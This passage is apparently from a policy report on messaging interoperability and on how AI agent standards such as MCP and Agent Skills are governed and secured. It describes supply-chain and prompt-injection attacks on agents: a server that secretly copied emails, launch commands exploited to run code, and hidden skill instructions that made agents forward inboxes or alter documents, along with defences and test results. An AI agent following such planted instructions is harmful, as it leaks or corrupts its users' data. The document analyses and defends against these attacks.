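A common protocol avoids that repetition. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the internet's standards body published in July 2023, sets out how the members of a group agree on encryption keys. It arranges the members in a tree so that one who changes keys can usually update the whole group with few operations. In a group of 1,000, an update takes about 10 encryptions with a full tree, compared with 999 if it were sent to each member separately.

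MLS leaves establishing who the members are to an authentication service, which the companies have to choose and trust. It doesn't define how to format a photo or a reply, or how to handle spam. Two companies could both implement MLS correctly and still be unable to exchange a message.

### Does federation freeze security?

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued in *The Ecosystem Is Moving* (2016) that federation, in which many independent companies run the same protocol, stops the protocol from improving because nobody can change it for everyone. Most email, for example, still lacked end-to-end encryption. XMPP's developers could write an extension for a new feature, but users could not count on the other person's app supporting it. WhatsApp, by contrast, had just finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion people through ordinary software updates.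 Marlinspike also thought people could leave a central service more easily than before, because their contacts were in their phones' address books.

One reply is that open systems can change if a few powerful participants push the rest, as browser makers did with web encryption. In *On Privacy versus Freedom* (2020), Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of the federated messaging network Matrix, replied that designers can plan for change from the start. Each Matrix chat room has a version number, so one room can move to new rules without waiting for the others. Matrix's main app turned on end-to-end encryption by default for new private chats in May 2020. That was four years after WhatsApp and for far fewer people, so Marlinspike seems to have been right about speed.

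But a central service can also remove a control quickly. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in the United Kingdom, after the government demanded access to encrypted data. In a federated network, a government would have to pressure many operators to get the same result.

WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Skype and Google Messages all adopted Signal's encryption design without connecting to Signal. They could use a tested design instead of inventing one, and each controlled its own timetable. Companies can therefore share a safety control without opening their services to each other, but this doesn't protect conversations between services.

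### What does European law require of WhatsApp?

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act makes the largest messaging services connect with smaller ones that ask. So far it applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. The company must provide the connection free of charge and fulfil a reasonable request within three months. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out deadlines for each type of message:

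| Feature | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | September 2027 |

The law requires a connection to preserve the level of security that the large service gives its own users, including any end-to-end encryption. Meta may take further security measures if they are necessary and proportionate, the same test that applies to operating systems. Blessing and Anderson object that "level of security" leaves much unclear, because security depends on far more than how two apps exchange keys.

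Meta requires other services to use the Signal protocol or equally strong encryption. In its legal compliance report, Meta (2026) describes two ways to connect. It prefers that the other service's app connect directly to WhatsApp's server. Each outside user then needs a separate connection, so a spammer cannot send a flood of messages through one channel and pretend they came from many people. Alternatively, the other company can put its own server between its app and WhatsApp's server. Meta added this option after other companies asked for it, but says it makes spam and abuse harder to detect.

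With the direct method, as with Beeper Mini, an outside app uses the larger service's own system, but Meta has agreed to the connection and can set conditions in a contract. Meta's agreement weakens the argument that such a connection is too dangerous to allow at all, although it doesn't show that Beeper's unauthorised version was safe.

Meta warns that even with these rules, it can no longer guarantee that only the sender and intended recipients can read a message, because the other app might, for example, copy it to an unencrypted backup after delivery. The warning is correct, though it also suits Meta's commercial interests. In a group chat, one app that stores messages insecurely could expose everyone's messages.

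The law can also discourage services with stricter privacy rules than WhatsApp's from connecting. Signal and Threema declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. Requiring WhatsApp's level of security protects WhatsApp users, but it doesn't help a service that collects less metadata and would have to share more of it to connect.

### Who has connected to WhatsApp?

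Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) announced the first partners, two small services called BirdyChat and Haiket, 20 months after the first deadline. BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is a work messenger that identifies people by their work email addresses. Haiket focuses on voice messages. European Commission staff wrote in April 2026 that both had launched, but Meta's report a month earlier had described Haiket as still in testing. Other services had expressed interest but had not connected.

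WhatsApp opened group chats in Europe to one outside app, Balsio, on 4 December 2026. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither of Meta's two named partners is a major rival. Balsio limits mixed groups to 20 people, according to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026). Although the messages are encrypted, members can see WhatsApp users' phone numbers and Balsio users' email addresses.

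Neither company has published the number of people who use the connection. In May, BirdyChat said that 50,000 people had joined its waiting list and that about 40 million WhatsApp users would see a banner about the service, according to PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* (2026), but neither is a count of users. InternetUA's *WhatsApp дозволив спілкуватися з користувачами інших месенджерів, але є обмеження* (2026) reports a more informative figure from Balsio, which says that about a third of its messages over six months went to WhatsApp users. The connection therefore seems to matter to Balsio's customers, but the total number of messages is unknown, so a third of it could still be very few.

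WhatsApp's default probably keeps the number down. Third-party chats are off until a user turns them on, and Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* says this makes the feature largely useless. If 5% of WhatsApp users had turned it on, a Balsio user with 40 contacts on WhatsApp could reach about two of them. For a group chat with nine WhatsApp users, all nine must have the setting on. Even if half of all users had turned it on independently of each other, the chance that all nine had done so would be only about 1 in 500. In practice people can ask their friends to change the setting, but having to ask gives them a reason to use WhatsApp instead.

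Meta says the default lets people make an informed choice about weaker guarantees. The law says users must remain free to decide, and many people would not want strangers on unfamiliar apps to contact them. But Meta also benefits when few people connect. A less restrictive default could deliver messages from existing contacts as requests, which the user could accept or refuse.

Low use makes the connection's security record hard to judge, as it did with ChatGPT plugins. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that it was too early to extend the duty to connect to social networks, partly because the messaging rules had not applied for long enough. In a separate dispute over AI chatbots on WhatsApp, the Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore rivals' access, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*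 (2026).

### iPhone and Android connected first and encrypted later

Rich Communication Services (RCS) is the mobile industry's replacement for SMS. It adds features such as typing indicators and better photos, but for years the shared standard had no end-to-end encryption. Google added its own encryption to Google Messages, but it worked only if everyone in the chat used a compatible app.

Apple began to support RCS in September 2024. Messages between iPhones and Android phones gained the new features but not end-to-end encryption, because Google's encryption was not part of the standard. This was no worse than SMS, which also lacked it. Conversations looked more modern, but the companies carrying them could still read them. In December 2024, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging after hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone networks.

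The GSMA, the industry body that maintains RCS, published rules in March 2025 for end-to-end encryption using MLS. Apple, which had helped develop the rules, promised to adopt them. In February 2026 it began testing encrypted RCS in a trial version of iOS 26.4 and said it would release the feature in a later update. Apple warned in its notes that encryption would not work with every device or mobile network, so people would still need to check whether a conversation was encrypted.

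RCS therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about federation. Several companies agreed on strong encryption, but Apple began testing it 17 months after first connecting and almost ten years after WhatsApp encrypted its own service. If Apple and Google had waited for encryption before connecting, people would have kept using SMS, which would have protected them no better. The two companies might have had more reason to finish the encryption sooner, although nobody can test that.

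### What decided whether protection rose or fell?

| Connection | What people would otherwise have used | Effect on who can read messages |
|---|---|---|
| Beeper Mini | SMS | Mobile networks lost access |
| Nothing Chats | SMS | A new company gained access |
| XMPP servers that required encryption | Unencrypted links between some servers | People monitoring those links lost access |
| WhatsApp and Balsio | WhatsApp, email or another app | Depends on the alternative |
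| iPhone and Android RCS without encryption | SMS | Little change |
| iPhone and Android RCS with encryption | RCS without encryption | Mobile networks and RCS providers lose access |

The service people would have used without a connection matters most in the case of WhatsApp and Balsio. If a client and a designer would have used ordinary email, an encrypted chat protects them better. If both would have used WhatsApp, the connection adds a second company and a second app that could fail.

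Protection was strongest where services had to use encryption to connect. The XMPP operators could refuse an unencrypted link, and Meta can refuse a partner whose encryption is too weak. Neither could use this method to control what happened to messages after delivery. WhatsApp's server cannot detect whether another app stores messages carelessly, just as an MCP server cannot tell whether a host asked its user before answering "yes". A contract, an inspection or a test of the app can cover some of what the protocol cannot check.

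## Who decides what the agent standards require?

A new control becomes an MCP requirement only if a group of eight people votes for it, and its two leaders, who both work for Anthropic, can veto the result. Agent Skills and Agent Plugins have their own committees, so a control that spans all three formats needs approval from all three groups.

### How a change enters MCP

Suppose an engineer wants MCP to require every host to ask a person before a tool deletes data. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, the idea would go through four stages:

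1. The engineer writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal and looks for a maintainer to sponsor it. Anyone can do this, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when it introduced the process.
2. A working group may take up the proposal. A Model Context Protocol template for these groups lets their leads close a proposal that does not fit the roadmap. They must record their reasons, and the engineer can appeal to the core maintainers.
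3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, vote on it.
4. The lead maintainers can veto the outcome.

If a proposal fails at any of these stages, the existing text stands. That text recommends approval steps but doesn't require them, so opponents of a stronger rule need to block it at only one stage.

The voting group consists of six core maintainers and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Delimarsky became the second lead in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's description of the roles, the leads can appoint core maintainers directly, and only the leads can remove them. The leads have no fixed term.

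No company has a reserved seat. Maintainers serve as individuals and keep their roles if they change jobs. Model Context Protocol's original governance proposal justified this rule partly as a way to "prevent capture by any single organization". But Bucknall and colleagues found that all eight maintainers worked for companies in the foundation's top membership tier. Even maintainers who vote sincerely as individuals can know their employer's product needs best.

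Changing these rules is harder than changing the protocol. Only the lead maintainers can propose an amendment. Two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation company that holds the project must then approve it. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that only two people, the lead maintainers, can decide to make the project more accountable. This slightly overstates the leads' power, because they can't pass an amendment alone. But the other six core maintainers can't propose one, and the leads could replace anyone who opposed them.

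### What does the foundation add?

The Agentic AI Foundation gives MCP a legal home, a budget and publicity. Its governing board controls the money and reviews proposals to add projects, while a technical committee oversees good practice across the projects. Neither body votes on MCP's text. The lead maintainers kept their authority when Anthropic donated the protocol.

Companies join the foundation at different membership tiers. In spring 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed the fees below for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

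| Tier | Fee | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for all gold members together | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | None | None |

The eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have held all eight seats since the foundation's launch, so a ninth company could not buy one.

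The founding companies also have a veto for the first three years. During that time, any platinum member that contributed a project can block new policies, the admission of new projects, changes to the charter and increases in the limit on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power.

For now, a single founding company can block a structural reform that the other members want. The founding companies have not used this power to keep the foundation small. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had grown from three projects to ten. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, described it as a place with "no single company controlling the outcome". That is true of the board, where each company has one vote in nine, but not of structural reforms.

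Alibaba contributed one of the new projects, OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code in isolation. The foundation now hosts both a sandbox and MCP, whose local servers need one, but MCP products don't have to use OpenSandbox. To require it, someone would have to put a proposal through the four stages.

### How do older bodies choose their leaders?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the internet's main protocols, including the encryption behind HTTPS. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group. The groups decide by "rough consensus". The chair often judges this by how loudly people hum for or against an idea, and has to make sure the group addresses objections.

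The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is a closer comparison because it also belongs to the Linux Foundation and sells tiered memberships. Its best-known project is Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers.

| | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP | CNCF | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier members | At most eight | No limit | No membership |
| Board seats for lower tiers | One for gold, none for silver | Up to three each for gold and silver | Not applicable |
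| Voice for ordinary contributors | They can propose changes to MCP | They elect two board members; Kubernetes contributors elect its steering committee | Ten randomly chosen participants appoint the leaders |
| Removing leaders | Contributors have no way to do it | Kubernetes committee members serve two-year terms | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall |

The CNCF also has a technical board for companies that use its software but don't sell it. This matters for safety because a hospital or bank that runs someone else's agent bears losses that the agent's maker may not. The Agentic AI Foundation's top tier includes Bloomberg, whose main business is financial data, but the foundation reserves no seats for companies that only use the software.

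A project can have a strong leader without making that leader permanent. PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, also gives a lead maintainer the final say, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

Companies influence the IETF even though it is formally open. Participants speak for themselves, but employers pay many of them to take part full-time, and people from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019, though a few people do much of the work in most volunteer projects. Other critics report a confrontational culture that drives away nonprofits.

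IETF participants can replace leaders who favour one company, whereas MCP's contributors would have to start a rival protocol. The licence allows them to base it on MCP, but the copy would start with few tools and hosts, and most of the companies that could fund it already support MCP.

### Who governs Agent Skills and Agent Plugins?

The Agentic AI Foundation has governed Agent Skills since 22 October 2026. Sources disagree about who governs it mainly because they describe different dates. Willison noted in *Agent Skills* (December 2025) that the specification had its own repository, and guessed that it might later move to the foundation. George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO) found in *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (August 2026) that Anthropic was still the steward, with no charter, release schedule or process for sharing decisions.

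Li and colleagues described the Agentic AI Foundation as the steward of Agent Skills in a mid-October version of their paper, about a week before Anthropic announced the transfer in *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Anthropic gave up the name, the logo, the web domain and control of the repository.

Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the Agent Skills format as individuals. Soria Parra, one of its two lead maintainers, also helps lead MCP. Jones, writing for the foundation in *Agent Skills*, says a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the format.

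Anthropic has proposed that the project begin with numbered releases, a formal way to propose changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The guidance would not require hosts to do anything, but the proposal process would be a real change, because until October nobody outside Anthropic had a formal way to propose, for example, that every skill declare which files it needs.

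Agent Plugins is not part of the foundation and had not applied to join when it launched in August. According to Agent Plugins, its steering committee began with maintainers from the five companies that published the format. Anthropic, whose staff lead MCP, was not one of those companies and had nobody on the committee.

No single organisation owns the whole system, as Kirschner writes, and this division makes some controls harder to add. If a company wanted hosts to check a publisher's signature on a plugin, the Agent Plugins committee could define a signature for the package. But a remote tool server can change after the host has checked the package, so MCP's maintainers would have to cover the server's tools. The Agent Skills committee would have to cover skills that people install on their own.

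### Why would a company choose one forum over another?

The owner of a technology can often choose which body will approve it. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), users can't fully judge a technology themselves, so they rely on the body's approval. A strict body's approval is more convincing but harder to get. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users.

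Suppose, for example, that a format's hidden quality is worth between −10 and 10 to each user, with every value equally likely, and that each user gives up 4 to adopt it. Users will adopt an approved format if approved formats are worth at least 4 on average. A body that approves every format worth more than −2 just meets that condition, because those formats are worth 4 on average.

| Cost of adopting | Lowest quality the body can approve and still persuade users | Chance of approval |
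|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 20% |
| 8, with a concession worth 2 to users | 2 | 40% |

In the first row, half of the approved formats leave their users worse off, but users still accept the standards body's judgement because the good formats make up for the bad ones. An owner whose format is less attractive has to seek approval from a stricter body or offer a concession, such as a free licence or less control over later versions.

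MCP was already popular when Anthropic donated it. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts that the owner of a popular format can choose a friendly forum and concede little. Anthropic and its partners went further and founded a new forum, with rules that preserved the lead maintainers' authority and gave project donors a veto. This fits the model, but we can't infer Anthropic's motives from it, because a founder who cared only about a coherent design might have wanted the same rules.

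The model also suggests why a friendly forum might leave out safety controls. The owner has to persuade only the people who adopt the format, not other people an agent might harm.

### Why do committees slow down when money is at stake?

An open committee has a different weakness, which is that commercial conflicts can slow it down. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe studied the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was turning into a business. Standards took longer to finish over this period, and the delays were greater where companies were more heavily involved. Simcoe did not find the same pattern in documents that did not set standards, which suggests that the delays came from conflicts over who would benefit, and not only from harder technical problems.

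Suppose two companies would both gain from a shared signature format, with 5 a month going to the company whose design wins and 4 to the other. Over five years, a company that gives in at once gets 240. If it holds out for a year and then wins, it gets 5 a month for the remaining 48 months, which is also 240. It would therefore accept a delay of up to 12 months to get its own design. If winning were worth only 4.1 a month, it would accept a delay of only about six weeks.

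Signing tools could easily cause this kind of conflict, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would each save work if the method used in its own catalogue became the standard. This may help explain why MCP has no rule for signing tools, whereas its login rules came largely from OAuth, an existing standard.

### Can a small group impose security faster?

A small group with the final say can end such a standoff, so Bucknall and colleagues accept that MCP's concentrated leadership may help its security. While Anthropic still owned the protocol, its maintainers replaced a flawed method of registering hosts with a new preferred one about four months after it was proposed. Apple likewise shortened the life of web certificates on its own after a broader forum voted against doing so.

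The history of the internet also shows how slow a broad committee can be. In the 1980s, international standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's protocols, with support from governments and large computer makers. National delegations negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built working products, and their compromises made the specifications very complex. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their own work by email over the internet's protocols.

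But the faster group had not made its protocols secure. The internet's early designers trusted one another and gave security a low priority. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread by itself and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. A small group can reject security measures as quickly as it can adopt them.

Bucknall and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between government *by* the people and government *for* the people. Users might reasonably accept unelected maintainers who keep them safe, but they have no way to remove maintainers who stop doing so.

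### The dispute over local servers

In the April 2026 dispute over how hosts start local tool servers, the people in charge of MCP could have imposed a fix and chose not to. The official SDKs run the launch command in a host's settings without checking it, and some products let outsiders influence those settings.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company's researchers used this weakness to run commands on six live services. The company estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It sells software that detects the problem, so it benefits from the attention. Still, its researchers made more than 30 reports to individual projects, which led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

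OX Security suggested limiting the SDKs to verified servers or allowing only commands on an approved list. It argued that either change would protect every product at once.

Anthropic declined and left the safeguards to each product's developers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. A local server can already run code on the user's computer, so the SDK is not designed to protect the host from it. Anyone who wants to limit a server's access has to isolate it, because the SDK's connection to local servers "is not a sandbox".

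That reasoning is sound when a user deliberately installs a malicious server. It is weaker when a stranger changes the settings of a product someone else runs, because the user did not choose what runs. Leaving the problem to each product also worked poorly. Of the ten products on OX Security's published list, three had a fix and one had a warning. For the other six, the list recorded only that OX Security had reported the flaw.

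The proposed fixes had problems too. Launching only verified servers would have stopped existing local servers from starting until their authors and hosts adapted. Someone would also have had to verify the servers, and OX Security itself got a malicious test package into nine of the 11 registries it tried. An approved list would have been easier to introduce, but one of the ten products already had one, and the researchers got around it. Either change would have protected hosts only after they updated.

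MCP had belonged to the foundation for four months by then, but OX Security directed its criticism at Anthropic. This made sense in practice because both lead maintainers were Anthropic employees and could have vetoed any proposal another company submitted to change the SDKs. The foundation's board had no vote on such proposals.

A broader committee might well have reached the same decision. The other large members also run hosts and tool servers, so the change would have burdened them too. Companies that run agent software they did not write had the most to gain, but neither MCP nor the foundation reserves a seat for them.

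## What could make a shared standard carry stronger controls?

Bucknall and colleagues report that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark "built trust over 15 versions" and then secretly began copying emails to an outside server. Users had agreed to let it send email, and it continued to do so, so an approval step before each call would probably not have exposed the change. Stronger controls have to handle cases like this as well as cruder attacks.

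Bucknall and colleagues suggest three measures based on how HTTPS spread: warnings in the official SDKs, free tools for scanning and certifying servers, and purchasing rules that require certified servers. They add that these measures can help only once the specification defines secure behaviour, which MCP's does not yet do for many important features.

### Safer defaults in the SDKs

MCP's maintainers could change the official SDKs so that a host warns its user before connecting to an unverified server, or cannot send tool calls until its developer adds an approval step. Tool authors would not have to do anything. Host developers would do most of the work, building the dialogs and answering complaints.

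Such a change could reach many products. If the 1,386 SDK-based hosts in Majeed and colleagues' survey lack approval steps as often as the whole sample does, about 870 of them have none. If the developers of half of these hosts kept the new default, the share of all surveyed hosts with an approval step would rise from 37% to about 62%. That estimate is probably too high, because developers would have to update first and some of these hosts have no person to give approval.

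Adding stronger controls early would help. Bucknall and colleagues cite research on how people judge prices, which suggests that buyers used to a cheap, insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid that price had the insecure product never existed.

More approval steps may not bring more protection, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading (*approval fatigue*). Anthropic's testers became less careful in this way, so requiring approval for every tool call by default could weaken the control it was meant to add. *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance on a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends keeping approvals for rare steps with serious consequences. This recommendation is opinion, but it fits Anthropic's test results.

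An SDK could also request the user's approval only when a server changes its tools, instead of before every call. If an assistant uses 20 servers and makes 100 calls a day, approving every call would take about 3,000 requests a month. If each server changes its tools once a month, approving only the changes would take 20. The change to the Postmark server would still not have triggered a request if its tool looked the same from outside.

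### Attested admission: checking a server before using it

Metere proposed a system in May 2026 that lets a host check a server before it uses any of the server's tools. The server's operator publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. It states who runs the server and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The host then makes these checks:

1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
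2. The signer's key is on the host's own list of trusted keys and has not expired.
3. That signer may vouch for the stated class of data. For example, a key that the host trusts for internal memos cannot clear a server for medical records.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The class is high enough for the task and, if the document lists permitted web addresses, the server is at one of them.

If any check fails, the host refuses the server in strict mode and warns the user in permissive mode. Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools its operator has approved for that server, and it records each decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

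A host can use the tool list and the log without the server's help. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted to use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no signed description of itself, so Enclawed wrote and signed its own, listing tools for reading and drafting mail. If hidden text leads the model to request a tool that isn't on the list, such as one that deletes every message, the host refuses before it sends anything. A server's own signed description, however, has no effect until the server publishes it and hosts check it.

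Metere had a language model, Llama 3.2, invent ways around the system. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on its list and all 14,378 forged documents. The refusals were to be expected, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted key to sign with. They show that the code follows the design, but not what would happen if an attacker stole a key or misused a permitted tool. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to particular web addresses. Metere fixed the flaw.

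Any company could build a system like this alone, but other companies' hosts wouldn't be able to interpret its documents. Metere therefore wants MCP's maintainers to agree on one optional format. It could fit within the framework for extensions in MCP's July version. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* lists that framework among the version's three most important changes. The only known uses of the format so far are in Enclawed's own products. Metere writes that the formal specification has not yet gone to the maintainers, though the paper also cites a companion proposal in MCP's public repository.

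### ETDI: noticing when a tool changes

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) focuses on impostors and on tools that turn malicious after a user has approved them. In its scheme, a tool's author signs its definition, which includes its description, inputs, version number and permissions. When a host first encounters the tool, it verifies the signature, asks the user for approval and stores a fingerprint of the definition, a short code that changes if the content does. The host asks for approval again if the author releases a new version or if the content changes under the same version number.

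Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that a user allows to change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider alters the code to also search the user's documents for financial information, without changing the tool's name or version. ETDI could miss this attack because the fingerprint covers the tool's definition, not its code. The definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, but an attacker can often change what the code does without changing that interface. The host would need a sandbox or a permission limit to stop the search.

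Signatures work only if both tool authors and hosts adopt them. Without signatures, a host could still store a fingerprint of each tool definition and ask the user to approve the definition again if it changes. That would catch later changes but not an impostor tool that the user approved at the start.

Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but report no measurements of how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or how users respond to repeated requests. They acknowledge that managing keys would burden authors and that hosts would have to design the new requests carefully.

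### SkillGuard: enforcing permissions for skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies permission limits to skills, much as Android does to apps. Each skill has a manifest that lists what the skill may do, such as read files or send data to a website. Before each tool call, SkillGuard identifies which permission the call needs and checks it against the manifest. Commands are harder to judge because they may run a script that does several things, so a second AI agent reads the script and lists the permissions it needs.

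For example, a skill for editing Word documents needs to read and write files. In one test, an attacker adds a "backup" step whose script uploads the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest doesn't permit sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

Pan and colleagues tested three agents with 50 skills that contained malicious instructions. Some instructions blended in with the skill's normal text and others were obvious. The table shows how many of the 50 attacks succeeded against each agent.

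| Agent and model | Blended, without SkillGuard | Blended, with SkillGuard | Obvious, without SkillGuard | Obvious, with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 27 | 28 | 18 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All three, out of 150 | 53 | 31 | 55 | 27 |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks by about 42% when the attacks blended in and 51% when they were obvious. Claude Code's numbers are too small to show a difference. But Codex completed only 32 of 41 legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, compared with 40 without it, while the other two agents completed as many as before. Token use, a measure of how much text the models process, rose by about 25% on average. Codex took almost twice as long, whereas Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop after a refusal. Newer models may behave differently.

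In the SkillGuard experiment, the researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill. This gave SkillGuard an important advantage because the attack had to stay within permissions that an honest author would have chosen. A malicious author could declare permission to send data to the web. SkillGuard can ask the user about sensitive permissions, but the researchers approved every declared request automatically. They correctly call their results a lower bound because real users might refuse some requests, but approval fatigue suggests that users would refuse few.

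Some attacks succeeded without any extra permission. One made an email skill forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which required the same permissions as sending ordinary email. Another made the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it was editing. A list of permitted addresses could stop the forwarding, but no permission can block harmful edits while allowing useful ones. Permissions and address lists limit what an agent can do after it reads a hidden instruction, but the model may still follow it.

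A host can adopt SkillGuard without waiting for skill authors if it writes the manifests itself, as the researchers did, though that would be a lot of work for a large catalogue. SkillGuard also runs through hooks, which the shared Agent Plugins format leaves out, so users would have to install it separately in each host. It would be easier to distribute the manifest with the skill.

### How the three proposals would handle the same attacks

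| Attack | Attested admission | ETDI | SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor copies a known publisher's tool | Refuses the server in strict mode | Rejects or flags the false signature | Does not check publishers |
| An approved server adds a tool that deletes data | Refuses the tool | Asks the user | Blocks the call if it needs an undeclared permission |
| A remote server's code changes, but its tools look the same | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
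| A hidden instruction misuses a permitted tool | Allows it | Usually allows it | Usually allows it |

The Postmark attack belongs in the third row for anyone who connected to a remote copy of such a server. A user who ran the server locally could stop the attack with a sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark. With a remote server, the user has to rely on someone else to inspect the code or watch where the data goes.

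The proposals work at different points, so a host could combine them, but none is part of the July version of MCP or the Agent Skills format.

### Conformance tests that include safety

A conformance test could show whether a product performs all the required checks, including those that honest partners wouldn't notice were missing. Metere's proposal includes 11 test cases. Each starts from a valid signed document, and most change one detail, such as the expiry date of the signer's key or the web address. The host must accept two of the documents and refuse the other nine.

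MCP's login rules could be tested the same way. A test program could pose as a malicious authorisation server, return the wrong issuer's name and check whether the host stops. Another could register a host with an attacker's return address, which almost every server that Zhou and colleagues tested would have accepted. The maintainers would have to write the tests, and companies would pay to run them and fix any faults. The costs should be modest for exact rules, because software can run the tests automatically before each release.

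Approval steps are harder to test. A program could check that no call reaches the server until a simulated user accepts it, but it could not easily judge whether a real person would understand the approval dialog. Testers would also need to use the product's default settings, or a company could pass with the approval step turned on and then ship the product with it turned off. And a test changes little unless failing it has consequences, such as being left out of a product directory.

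### What could large hosts refuse?

A host with enough users can make signing worthwhile for tool authors by refusing unsigned tools. It could also make declaring permissions worthwhile by refusing any skill without a manifest. Authors would do most of the work, while the host would risk losing users whose favourite skills disappeared.

Requiring a manifest would make some dishonesty by skill authors easier to spot, though authors could still lie. If the manifests for 100 document-editing skills list only permission to read and write files, and another also lists permission to send data to the web, it is clear which skill the host should inspect first.

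The host would still need a sensible rule for sensitive permissions. Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 published skills and sorted the permissions they needed by risk. About three-quarters fell into the "dangerous" or "system" classes. Refusing every skill that needed such a permission would therefore remove much of the catalogue, and asking the user each time would bring back approval fatigue. A host could instead allow those permissions within limits, such as one folder or one web address.

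Strict rules can also shut out small developers. If a security review costs $5,000, a developer with a million users pays half a cent per user, but one with 1,000 users pays $5 per user. Attested admission could create a similar barrier if every large host trusted different signers and each signer charged a fee. Hosts could lower the barrier by accepting free automated checks for low-risk tools and paying for human review of tools that can delete data or move it elsewhere.

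### Free scanning and misleading badges

Registries could scan every tool server and skill before listing it. The registry's operator or its sponsors would pay for the scans, and honest authors would have little extra work. But the official MCP registry has put off source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until later versions, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

Scanning only new entries would miss servers that turn malicious later, as the Postmark server did after 15 versions, so the registry would have to scan every release. Even then, it could scan a remote server's tool descriptions but not the code behind them. Scanners also raise false alarms, so server authors need a quick way to challenge them.

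A registry might want to give a badge to tools that pass its checks, but badges can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed privacy and trust seals with other sites. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal from BBBOnline, a stricter scheme, appeared to be a sign, though a weak one, that a site was trustworthy.

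Suppose, for example, that a badge costs 1. A well-known honest company gains only 0.5 from it, because customers already trust the company, while an unknown dishonest publisher gains 5. If the issuer checks almost nothing, only the dishonest publisher applies. If the issuer checks carefully enough to catch nine in ten dishonest applicants, the publisher's expected gain falls to 0.5, which is less than the badge costs. The honest company still has no reason to apply, so the issuer would also have to lower the price or persuade a large host to require the badge.

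Tools still need a careful check even when scanning is free. A badge should also state what someone checked and when. Users would learn more from "No known malware in version 15" than from "verified", and the more specific label would not imply anything about version 16.

### Purchasing rules

Governments and large companies can refuse to buy agent products that lack particular controls. Vendors pay for the controls first, then pass some of the cost on to buyers. This can work without a new law, and may not need a new list of requirements. Metere points out that NIST's existing catalogue of security controls already includes ones that limit access, control where sensitive information goes, and record access decisions. A hospital could ask an agent vendor to show how its product meets each one.

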